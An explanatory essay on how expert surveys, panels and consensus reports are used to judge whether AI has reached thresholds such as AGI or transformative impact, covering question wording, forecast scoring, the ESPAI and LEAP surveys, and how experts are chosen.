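# Using expert surveys and expert consensus to judge whether a technology has reached a transformative threshold

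## What experts are asked when they judge a threshold

A capability threshold is a stated level of what a technology can do. People use these thresholds to settle forecasts or trigger policies. Some are easy to check. For example, an aircraft's instruments can show whether it has flown faster than sound. But a government may want to know whether a technology is transformative, meaning that it changes society on the scale of electricity, industry or agriculture. An investor may want to know whether a company has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. No instrument can measure either, so people who need an answer poll experts, convene panels, read experts' editorials and reports, or wait until most experts agree. Most current cases concern AI, but the same difficulty arises with quantum computing and energy, and it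 arose with earlier technologies.

### Why the answer takes judgement

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man gave a definition or a test. No empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

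Brockman did point to one result. It came from ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, in which a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that built the games, reports two scores for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model got 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when OpenAI's software preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. In the second setup it also needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. Even on a test with clear rules and a large human comparison group, somebody has to decide which setup counts. The foundation does not treat either score as proof of AGI, because its games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks.

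Two Australian researchers raised further objections in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said that ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of intelligence, and that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney criticised the definition in OpenAI's charter, under which AGI outperforms humans "at most economically valuable work". She said that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation, institutions and what a society chooses to reward, none of which a laboratory can measure by running the model again.

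Experts may also have to judge cost. A common survey milestone, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), is the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A system that did every task better than people but cost ten times the human wage would not qualify. The "transformative" threshold is even further from what benchmarks measure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American policy research organisation RAND, reports that forecasters often take the term to mean a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. Growth depends on what firms, workers and governments do with a technology after it exists.

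In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) argues that more evidence about AI systems will not necessarily settle whether they are AGI, because rival definitions measure different things: performance on tasks, replacement of paid labour, resemblance to a human cognitive profile, or speed in learning new skills. He used six positions in the literature to judge the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held under the performance-based position but not under three others. The economic position could not settle it without evidence about jobs, and the sixth did not give a yes-or-no answer. He did the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may already be out of date, but his point that the definitions measure different things does not depend on the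 scoring.

People who agree about the measurements can still disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the "AI 2027" scenario, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is decades off. A crucial difference between them is how far they trust benchmark gains as a sign of progress towards human-level AI. Two forecasters could therefore predict the same scores for next year and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive.

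### Four different questions

Reports of expert opinion often run together four questions that need separate answers:

1. Has the technology crossed the threshold?
2. When will it cross?
3. What will experts say about it at some later date?
4. Should anyone act on it now?

An invented example shows how the questions differ. Suppose engineers build a vat in which microbes turn air, water and electricity into flour. A government sets the threshold as the ability to supply half the country's flour from vats for less than the price of wheat flour, and it asks a food chemist four questions. Has the vat crossed the threshold? She says no, because the only pilot plant makes flour at three times the price of wheat flour. When will it cross? She gives a 20% chance by 2035 and a 50% chance by 2045. Will most food scientists say by 2040 that it has crossed? She gives that a 60% chance, because her colleagues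 tend to quote running costs and leave out construction costs. Should the government do anything now? She says yes, because wheat farmers would need twenty years to change over, and she thinks a 20% chance of their losing their market by 2035 justifies starting now.

Her answers don't contradict each other. But a newspaper that reported the third as "expert expects cheap vat flour by 2040" would misrepresent her, because she thinks that outcome is unlikely, and a minister who heard only the first would conclude that there was nothing to do.

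The four questions are easy to confuse with AI because the same people answer all of them, sometimes in one interview. Information Age reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said shortly before the Astra release that AGI was "sort of" here, or close, and that declaring it would have no significance. He nearly answered yes to the first question but dismissed the fourth. The reverse combination is just as coherent. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of an aeroplane that 30% of experts expect to explode and 70% do not. A passenger who boarded because the experts had reached no consensus would be making a mistake about the fourth question, however well she understood the second.

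The third question is about the experts rather than the technology, and forecasters call the answer a metaprediction. They ask for one when they need a question that somebody can eventually settle. For example, members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of specialists and skilled forecasters, estimated the chance that most of the panel will one day agree that AGI exists.

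The first two questions must also specify what crosses the threshold. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events. First a capability exists, probably only inside the company that built it, then people use it widely, and finally it has measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads much faster, so the gap may not be the same for AI. Still, a computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right, and the average of their dates would not be a forecast of either event.

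### Four forms of expert opinion

In a survey, many people answer the same questions separately. Their answers can show how opinion is distributed within a defined group on a given date, but not whether that opinion is correct, as careful survey teams admit. Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 computer scientists in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, they wrote that the answers were valuable for understanding how researchers perceive risk, but did not predict what would happen.

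A deliberating panel is usually smaller, and its members exchange evidence before giving a judgement, so it can establish what informed people conclude after hearing one another's reasons. Its verdict can also have legal force if the parties agree to that beforehand. OpenAI and Microsoft did so in October 2025, when they provided for an expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI, as described in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*.

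An editorial or public declaration shows what the named people believe and why, but not how many of their colleagues agree. In a 2023 essay, three years before Brockman made the same claim, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University declared that AGI had arrived because language models could already do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that their argument depends on distinguishing generality from level of ability, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. By contrast, Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of AGI research, told Musser that Astra still lacks a creative spark.

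Finally, a group of experts may write a consensus report, agreeing on a single text. Such a report can state what they all accept and, if they are candid, where they disagree, but it takes time to produce. Sarma and colleagues note that the International AI Safety Report, a synthesis by experts from many countries published in January 2025, needed two updates by that November because AI capabilities were advancing too fast for its annual cycle.

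### Probabilities, medians and scores

Few experts can honestly name a single year when a technology will reach a threshold, so most careful questioners ask for probabilities, such as a 10% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2045. A forecaster's median year is the year when her probability reaches 50%.

"Median" also describes groups. A group's median answer is the middle one when the answers are lined up from lowest to highest. Unlike an average, it hardly moves if one respondent answers "the year 3000". A report that "the median expert expects AGI in 2050" usually combines both senses and leaves out the width of the forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), LEAP's experts gave 2050 as the median year for majority agreement that AGI exists, assuming such agreement ever comes. They also gave a 25% chance by 2039 and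 a 75% chance by 2065, so half of the probability lies outside that 26-year window.

A median also doesn't show how much the experts disagree. In 2025, LEAP's experts estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of hard mathematical questions. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of them gave 81% and another quarter gave 30%.

Asking experts for probabilities instead of vaguer judgments makes it possible to check their calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, events she gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and so on. Checking this takes many forecasts. Even well-calibrated forecasts can be uninformative. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day will be well calibrated, but her forecasts won't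 help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards a forecaster for telling the wet days from the dry ones as well. For a yes-or-no event it is the squared distance between the probability and the outcome:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance to an event, another gives 60%, and it happens. The first scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and the second (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16. Had it not happened, they would have scored 0.01 and 0.36. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, which makes 0.25 a useful mark to beat. Analysts average the scores over many questions, since one lucky guess proves little. (Some publications add up the squared distances for "yes" and "no", which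 doubles every figure.)

Squaring the error also gives experts a reason to report the probability they believe. Suppose an expert privately believes that an event has a 30% chance. If she says 30%, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, the lowest and therefore best she can expect from any answer. If she lowers her answer to 10% to seem cautious, her expected score rises to 0.25, and if she raises it to 60% to attract attention, it rises to 0.30.

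The Millennium question shows how the score applies to AI forecasts. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society recounts that one of the company's internal models generated the proof and that OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it. If the proof settles the question as a yes, the experts who gave 81% score about 0.04 and those who gave 30% score 0.49. Forecasts of AGI itself cannot yet be checked this way. Sarma and colleagues observe that experts necessarily lack a track record on AGI, so anyone who wants to grade them has to use their forecasts of other, smaller events and hope that the skill carries over.

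### When agreement counts as evidence

Agreement among experts is evidence only to the extent that they know something relevant and reached their views at least partly independently. In the flour vat example, suppose that an expert who examines a plant says "crossed" 70% of the time when the vat has crossed the threshold and 30% of the time when it has not. A listener who starts at even odds should move to 70% after hearing one such verdict. If three experts test three plants separately and all say "crossed", the listener should move to 93%, because 0.7³ ÷ (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 0.93. If all three only repeated the same test report, their verdicts count as one, and the listener should stay at 70%. If the experts would have said "crossed" equally often whether or not the vat had crossed the threshold, their agreement should not move the listener at all, however many of them there are.

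Real groups fall between these cases. 80,000 Hours compares the leaders of AI companies, published AI researchers and three sets of forecasters, and finds a different weakness in each. Company leaders see the next systems first, but their need to raise money may bias their judgment. Researchers understand the technology, but writing papers on one type of algorithm is poor practice for predicting a whole field. Skilled forecasters have good records on near-term politics and economics, but their skill may not transfer to something unprecedented. Because these weaknesses differ, agreement across the groups should count for more than agreement among the same number of people from one group.

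All the groups moved their AGI dates earlier in the years to 2025. Sarma and colleagues see a similar shift across surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, and they treat it as a stronger signal because the methods are independent. That seems partly right, since the methods do differ, but the people using them watched the same events, and ChatGPT surprised both researchers and forecasters. Some of the shared shift therefore comes from counting the same news several times, and any formula for pooling forecasts has to allow for this overlap.

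## Stating the threshold and wording the question

Researchers can combine experts' answers only if the experts answered the same question, which is hard to ensure. In 2025 LEAP's organisers asked their panel what percentage of weekly lesson time American schoolchildren would spend using AI-powered tutoring or teaching tools. Although the organisers had vetted the question, panellists read it in opposing ways, and Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) left it out of their analysis in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

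### What a threshold has to specify

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An expert can learn from this roughly what the company hopes to build, but not how to recognise it. She would need to know which tasks count, whose performance the system has to beat, and at what cost and how reliably. She would also need to know whether a laboratory prototype is enough, and which year's workers the system should be compared with.

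Survey designers have tried to fill these gaps. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs among authors at leading AI publication venues, has two milestones, HLMI and full automation of labor (FAOL). FAOL is the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. LEAP's 2026 survey used a more detailed definition of AGI, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, worded it differently in a footnote to its announcement.

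| Definition | Tasks | Compared with | Cost | Stage | Year of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | most economically valuable work | humans | none given | none given | none given |
| HLMI | every task | human workers | below the workers' | feasible | none given |
| FAOL | every occupation | human workers | below the workers' | feasible | none given |
| LEAP, main text | at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional | up to five times the human cost | on sale | 2025 |
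| LEAP, footnote | the vast majority of non-physical work tasks | top human performance | none given | on sale | none given |

The charter's "most" needs a unit. Suppose office work takes up 40% of a country's working hours but earns 55% of its wages. An AI system that outperforms people at all office work and at nothing else has passed the threshold if the judge counts wages, but not if the judge counts hours. "Every" is clearer, but then a single task that AI can't do is enough to keep the milestone from being reached. AI Impacts dealt with part of this problem by telling respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. LEAP's definition allows the system to fail at a tenth of the tasks in an occupation, but the system must meet that standard in every occupation the definition covers. A system that managed 99% of the tasks in accountancy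 and programming and 85% of those in psychotherapy would not qualify.

The length of a task matters too. METR's *AGI*, a short guide to definitions from an organisation that tests AI models, uses the term only for AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, including complex projects that last for months. A system could handle any single hour of such a project and still fail by the third week.

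The charter's "humans" could mean average adults or the best in the world. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard. Researchers at Google DeepMind avoided picking one standard. According to METR, their 2023 paper has five levels of AGI, from "Emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person at non-physical tasks) to "Superhuman" (better than every skilled person). They placed ChatGPT at the lowest level, so a "yes" when asked whether it was AGI would have been correct under their definition, but people could have disagreed about whether that meant AGI had arrived.

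LEAP's two wordings also set different human benchmarks. The main text requires the system to beat a professional who is better than nine in ten of her colleagues, while the footnote requires it to beat top human performance but sets no limit on cost. Outperforming the best radiologist is much harder than outperforming a very good one, so a forecaster with the footnote in mind might well give a later date. The institute attaches its results to the main-text version, so 2050 is best read as a forecast of that one. Anyone relying on the date should still check the questionnaire's wording.

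Cost can reverse a verdict. If a lawyer charges $1,000 for a brief and an AI system writes a better one for $3,000, the system meets LEAP's standard for that task but fails HLMI's. Reliability can also reverse a verdict, and most definitions address it only through verbs like "outperform". A system that writes a better brief nineteen times out of twenty and invents a precedent the twentieth time may outperform the lawyer on average, but a firm would not let it work alone. LEAP's organisers were more careful in an earlier question about scenarios for AI progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a critical post on the EA Forum, quotes them as counting a capability only if the system is typically at least as reliable as people who did the task professionally in 2025. In a 2026 question about software tasks that take an expert eight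 hours or more, the organisers set the bar at 80% success.

ESPAI's respondents read the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". For narrower milestones, such as folding laundry, AI Impacts defined "feasible" to mean that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. LEAP's definition of AGI, by contrast, requires the system to be on sale. A model kept for internal use could therefore meet ESPAI's threshold for HLMI for years without meeting LEAP's threshold for AGI.

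Without a fixed year of comparison, a standard based on human performance changes as people improve. Lawyers who work with AI tools may become faster and better, so a machine that could beat the lawyers of 2025 might not beat those of 2035. LEAP therefore fixes professional performance at its 2025 level. The definition of HLMI has no such date, and although it requires machines to be "unaided", it doesn't rule out aid for the human workers. A question can also include AI that helps people rather than working alone. The LEAP question about the Millennium Prize Problems covered AI that would "substantially assist" in a solution as well as AI that would find one alone, so its forecasts are not forecasts of machines doing mathematics unaided.

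### When the threshold is an effect on society

"Transformative" describes what happens to a society, so a list of tasks won't define it. LEAP's organisers borrowed the Technological Richter Scale from the American statistician Nate Silver, which is roughly logarithmic, like the earthquake scale. They used levels 5 to 10, where a leading brand of windscreen wipers is a 5, credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8, agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10. The panellists spread their probabilities over the levels that AI's net impact might reach by the end of 2040.

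Whether the experts think AI will probably be transformative by 2040 depends on where the threshold is set. In spring 2026 they gave, on average, 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Transformative AI is usually compared to electricity, which is at level 8, or to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which are at level 9. If matching electricity is enough, the experts' probability is 35 + 24 + 11 = 70%. If AI must match an agricultural or industrial revolution, the probability is 24 + 11 = 35%.

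Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone proposed names for three grades of transformative AI. Narrowly transformative AI would irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI would change most of life, as electricity did, and radically transformative AI would change it as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. These grades are easy to confuse. METR, for example, cites Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone for the idea of transformative AI but explains it as change comparable to the industrial revolution, which they classify as radically transformative.

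Historical comparisons are easy to understand, but applying them takes a lot of judgment. Even the word "net" is open to interpretation. If AI cured most cancers and also started a war, some people would call its net impact enormous and others would say the harm partly cancelled the benefit. Economic tests avoid this problem. METR lists two, $100 billion in profits and world growth of 10% a year, either of which accountants or statisticians could check. But these tests would miss much of what people mean when they compare AI with the printing press.

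### Tasks or occupations

ESPAI has the best evidence on how far wording moves experts' dates, because its organisers give different versions of a question to random subsets of respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, which 2,778 researchers answered. A question about automating all tasks (HLMI) got 1,714 answers, and one about automating all occupations (FAOL) got 774. For each question, about half the respondents gave the number of years until the milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the milestone's chance of being feasible within set numbers of years. Because assignment was random, large differences between the groups must come from the questionnaire.

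Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. The average curve reaches 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. These are therefore not quite the dates that the median expert gave, though writers often describe them that way. Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) gives the medians of the raw answers.

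| Median answer in 2023 | All tasks (HLMI) | All occupations (FAOL) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

So the curve-fitting didn't produce the gap between tasks and occupations. The gap also recurred, with the 50% dates more than sixty years apart in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

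The answers appear inconsistent. If a surgeon's job consists of tasks, and machines can do every task better and more cheaply, then machines can do the surgeon's job. Full automation should therefore be feasible no later than HLMI, but the respondents put it 69 years later. Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and say they do not know what explains it. Adamczewski considers it legitimate to treat the two as different framings of one question.

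A LEAP report co-author, replying to the critical post on the EA Forum, wrote that equating tasks with occupations is "reasonably disputed". One possible reason is that somebody who does a job also has to decide what to do next and notice when a plan has failed. A respondent may picture "every task" as a very long list of tests and "every occupation" as running a hospital. But deciding what to do next is a task too, and HLMI covers every task. So the objection explains how respondents could have pictured two different things, but it doesn't show that the definitions differ.

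The questionnaires also differed in ways unrelated to either word. Only the HLMI group read an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but that can't explain much of the difference in answers. Disruption alone would lower a 30% chance within twenty years to 2% only if respondents thought it about 93% likely that a catastrophe would stop automation altogether in that time.

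The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Before the FAOL group gave a date for all occupations, they gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a hard case first probably made them take "all" more seriously. Grace and colleagues also suggest, from their experience of testing the questions, that respondents may have included physical work when thinking about occupations but not tasks, or may have forecast adoption despite the instruction. The occupations that respondents named count somewhat against the physical-work explanation, because the largest category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. A future survey could separate these explanations by asking a random half of its respondents the same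 preliminary questions before the HLMI question.

Readers mostly hear about only one of the two dates. Adamczewski looked at twenty works that cited the 2023 results and found seven that reported a date for either milestone. Six gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and one gave both. He would rather pool the answers to both questions, which, with his other changes to the analysis, puts the 50% year at 2073. If the LEAP author is right that the questions differ, the pooled date is not a forecast of either event. Adamczewski replies that Grace and colleagues already pool answers across another large difference in wording, between asking for years and asking for probabilities.

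### Years or probabilities

The food chemist who gave cheap vat flour a 50% chance by 2045 would say 2045 if asked when the chance would reach 50%, and 50% if asked for the chance by 2045. The format makes no difference for a perfectly consistent forecaster.

ESPAI's respondents were not consistent in this way, at least as groups. Those who supplied years for HLMI gave it a 50% chance within 20 years, while those who supplied probabilities gave it only 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. The time to a 50% chance also doubles in the fitted curves, from 17 years to 34. On the question about retail salespeople, the median answer among respondents who supplied probabilities was a 50% chance by 2043, while about 85% of those who supplied years put the 50% date in 2043 or earlier.

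Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they give each equal weight. The results may differ because asking for a year assumes that there is one. A respondent who suspects that machines will never do every job can type 0% in one format but has to invent a date in the other. Some respondents did so, and the mean number of years until a 90% chance of full automation was about a million, which a few extremely large answers can produce. The set horizons may pull answers in the other direction, because respondents who see 10, 20 and 40 years may feel that they should leave some probability for later.

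The survey can still be useful for tracking changes in opinion. AI Impacts used nearly identical questions in 2022 and 2023, and the combined 50% date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. Even respondents given the format that produces later dates answered 34 years in 2023, less than the 37 years for both formats combined in 2022. If a wording makes everybody answer twenty years too late, it does so in both years, so the difference between them can still be informative. A government can therefore trust such a survey more for how opinion is moving than for the date itself.

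### Very small probabilities

The answer format matters most when the true probability may be tiny. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the probability of human extinction by 2100. According to an EA Forum post, the median was 5% when they answered with a percentage and 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X".

However, the people who answered "1 in X" also saw examples of other unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. These examples may have caused most of the drop, because someone who feels that extinction is much less likely than death by lightning could then start from a number far below 1%. We therefore can't tell from this result how much of the drop came from the format.

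The effect may also depend on who answered, because people who work with tiny probabilities every day might not have shifted their answers as much. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods describes the people tested only as "a group of respondents", and leaves open whether highly quantitative people would show the same effect. AI Impacts has a stake in this, since its own respondents gave a median of 5% to extinction or something similarly severe. It argues that someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% and felt obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1 rather than 5. It adds that respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of very capable AI gave similar or slightly higher figures than the rest.

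The argument about rounding is sound if respondents had a definite small number in mind. But if they had only a vague sense that extinction was unlikely, their answers could depend on whether they were given a scale from 0 to 100 or a comparison with lightning. The argument about people who had thought more about AI is weaker than it looks, because worry may have led them to think about it.

AI Impacts ran a wording experiment of its own on extinction, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the results. Random groups of between 655 and 1,321 people received one of three versions:

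- When the question was whether future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the median was 5%.
- When it was whether human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, the median was 10%.
- When it was whether AI advances would cause it within the next 100 years, the median was 5%.

The middle result is inconsistent with the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause the outcome and can't be likelier than all of them together. Respondents probably found the outcome easier to imagine once the question supplied a cause. The effect is smaller than the medians suggest. The means were 16.2% and 19.4%, and because people favour round numbers, a slight shift of opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%.

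Reference figures can influence more ordinary forecasts too. LEAP's panellists saw a figure of 2% for the share of American working hours in which people used generative AI, and their median forecast for 2030 was 18%. A later version of the study behind the 2% figure gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. Nobody knows what the panel would have forecast if it had seen 4.1% instead.

### Rewriting "AGI 2027"

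The October 2026 State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, contains nine predictions for the next twelve months. The last is "AGI 2027". In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), Lee (2026) points out that it is the only one without a definition. This is odd because the report's editors grade their predictions every autumn and check every part of a prediction, not just the easiest. By that standard, they judged two of the previous year's ten predictions right, five partly right and three wrong.

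Suppose somebody wanted to put "AGI 2027" to a panel of experts. The choices described above would turn it into a question roughly like this:

1. **Deadline.** "AGI will exist by 31 December 2027." This is now a sentence, but two people could look at the same model on that day and disagree.
2. **Tasks.** "By 31 December 2027, an AI system will be able to do at least 450 of 500 listed office tasks." The organisers publish the list before anybody makes a forecast, so that no judge can choose convenient tasks afterwards. Some of the tasks should take weeks.
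3. **People and year.** The system's work has to be better than the median professional's work from 2026. The organisers collect samples of that work now, since they can't go back for them later.
4. **Cost and reliability.** The system has to succeed in at least nine attempts out of ten, and each attempt may cost no more than the professional's fee.
5. **Stage.** Any company can buy the system. A demonstration inside a laboratory doesn't count.
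6. **Judge.** Three specialists in each occupation compare the work without knowing which of it came from a machine, and the majority decides.

The experts would then read:

> What is the probability that, by 31 December 2027, an AI system on general sale will be able to do at least 450 of the 500 listed tasks? A task counts only if, in at least nine attempts out of ten, the system does it better than the median professional did in 2026 and for no more than the professional's fee, as judged by a majority of three specialists who do not know which work is the machine's.

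The question also needs a rule for unexpected problems. For example, LEAP's question about FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, is settled by scores from Epoch AI, which runs the test. If no credible scores are available, the Forecasting Research Institute decides with advice from at least three experts from outside the panel. The question text also covers cases where the problems change, models do so well that Epoch stops reporting scores, or a model has seen the problems during training.

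A precise question about AGI can leave out abilities that some people consider essential. Somebody who thinks that general intelligence means learning unfamiliar skills quickly would say that 500 listed tasks don't test for it, and a roboticist would object that the list omits physical work. A LEAP author conceded on the EA Forum that no single question can meet every reasonable demand, and recommended reading LEAP as a portfolio of questions. That approach seems right for AGI. A panel could answer the question about office tasks alongside one about learning new games and another about economic growth, and a reader could see which of these milestones the experts expect soon.

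### Finding a bad question before it does harm

A draft question may seem clear to the person who wrote it but not to others, so it makes sense to watch someone else answer it. AI Impacts asks test respondents to explain aloud, as they take its survey, what they think each question means and how they are working out an answer. It tested its new questions for 2023 in several rounds of these interviews with computer science graduate students and others. If two people paraphrase the same sentence differently, its wording may be unclear.

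The cost rule in LEAP's scenario question can be read in two ways. It says that computation may cost no more than the salary of a human professional "using the same amount of time to attempt the task". Suppose a lawyer who earns $100 an hour needs ten hours to write a brief, and an AI system writes an equally good one in six minutes for $50. A reader who compares the $50 with the $1,000 the lawyer earns for the whole job will conclude that the system passes. A reader who takes "the same amount of time" to mean the system's six minutes, for which the lawyer earns $10, will conclude that it fails. A pilot interviewer would quickly find this problem by asking for a worked example. Asking whether the question is clear would probably miss it, because both readers would say yes.

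Interviews don't catch everything, as the LEAP question about schools showed. The second safeguard is to write two or more versions of the question that ought to get the same answer and give them to random groups in the real survey. Each version then gets fewer answers, which is a real drawback for a small panel, but sampling error is often a smaller problem than wording. In ESPAI, the switch from years to probabilities moved the HLMI date by 17 years, while opinion moved it by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. If the versions disagree by that much, the organisers should publish each result with the wording that produced it. Agreement is some reassurance, though the versions could share a fault. With only one version, the organisers can't check for disagreement at all, and their single date will look more solid than it is.

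## Choosing the experts and reaching them

Few people know enough to answer every part of even a well-worded question. In the flour vat example, a chemical engineer could say whether the microbes' yield can still rise, and a baker could say whether the flour makes decent bread. An agricultural economist could estimate how fast mills would switch. A forecaster could add the base rate, meaning how often pilot plants have later reached the costs their builders promised.

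Questions about AI also need different kinds of experts. People who build AI systems know what the next ones will probably do, but a lawyer is better at judging a legal brief, and an economist knows how slowly firms tend to reorganise around a new tool. ESPAI's organisers asked AI researchers when machines could replace surgeons. The respondents could judge how fast machines were improving, but few probably knew much about surgery. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents may also lack expertise in the non-technical factors that affect progress.

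*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which reports the University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, objects to asking researchers for such forecasts at all, because doing so treats them as having privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain they are. It cites a finding from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed. If that holds for AI, executives will sound more certain than the researchers they employ, but won't know more. AI Impacts replies that every AI policy already relies on somebody's guess, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than those of whoever happens to be in the room. That is a good reason to survey researchers, but it doesn't justify surveying only them.

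### How much the choice changes the answer

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked several groups for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report that the median was 0.38% among superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. It was 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among general specialists in existential risk, more than twelve times the superforecasters' median.

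Some of these groups were small, with 15 people in the last one, so the gaps between the kinds of expert could be due to chance. The gap between the superforecasters and the existential-risk specialists probably isn't, because their 95% intervals (0.10% to 0.75% and 1.9% to 14%) don't overlap. But people seldom make a career of studying a danger they consider negligible, so the specialists' median partly reflects who enters the field.

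The choice of group matters for capability thresholds too. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of staff at the AI company Anthropic expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults.

Differences within a profession can be smaller. In ESPAI's 2023 round, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from HLMI, such as human extinction. According to AI Impacts, the figure was 56% among those with more than 10,000 citations and 48% among those with at least twenty years in their field. Where respondents had studied mattered more for dates. Those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America, so a survey's mix of countries can change its headline year.

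### Four ways to find respondents

ESPAI's organisers defined experts as people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues, and found email addresses for 92% of them. The London team emailed a random selection of authors whose AI papers were posted to an online research archive between January 2020 and February 2024. This broader group included scientists from other fields who apply AI and social scientists who study it. For example, a radiologist who had co-authored one paper on reading scans by machine could count as an AI researcher in London's survey but not in ESPAI's.

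| | ESPAI 2023 | London survey |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 20,066, of which 1,607 failed | 99,516 |
| People who opened or started it | 3,270 | 7,595 |
| People who finished | 2,650 | 5,318 |
| Respondents in the results | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Payment | $50 | none |
| Dates | 5–24 October 2023 | 20 June–22 July 2024 |

The response rates usually quoted for these surveys aren't comparable because they count different people. ESPAI's 15% is the share of working addresses from which somebody answered at least one question. For the London survey, O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which counts everybody who started, while AI Impacts gives 4%, which counts only the answers the team analysed. The rates are about 18% for ESPAI and 8% for London if we count everyone who opened the questionnaire, or 15% and 4% if we count only the people in the published results. ESPAI's rate is higher on both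 measures, probably in part because it paid respondents. Its organisers first tried the survey on two random groups of 1,003 people, one with payment and one without, and decided to pay everybody after seeing the replies.

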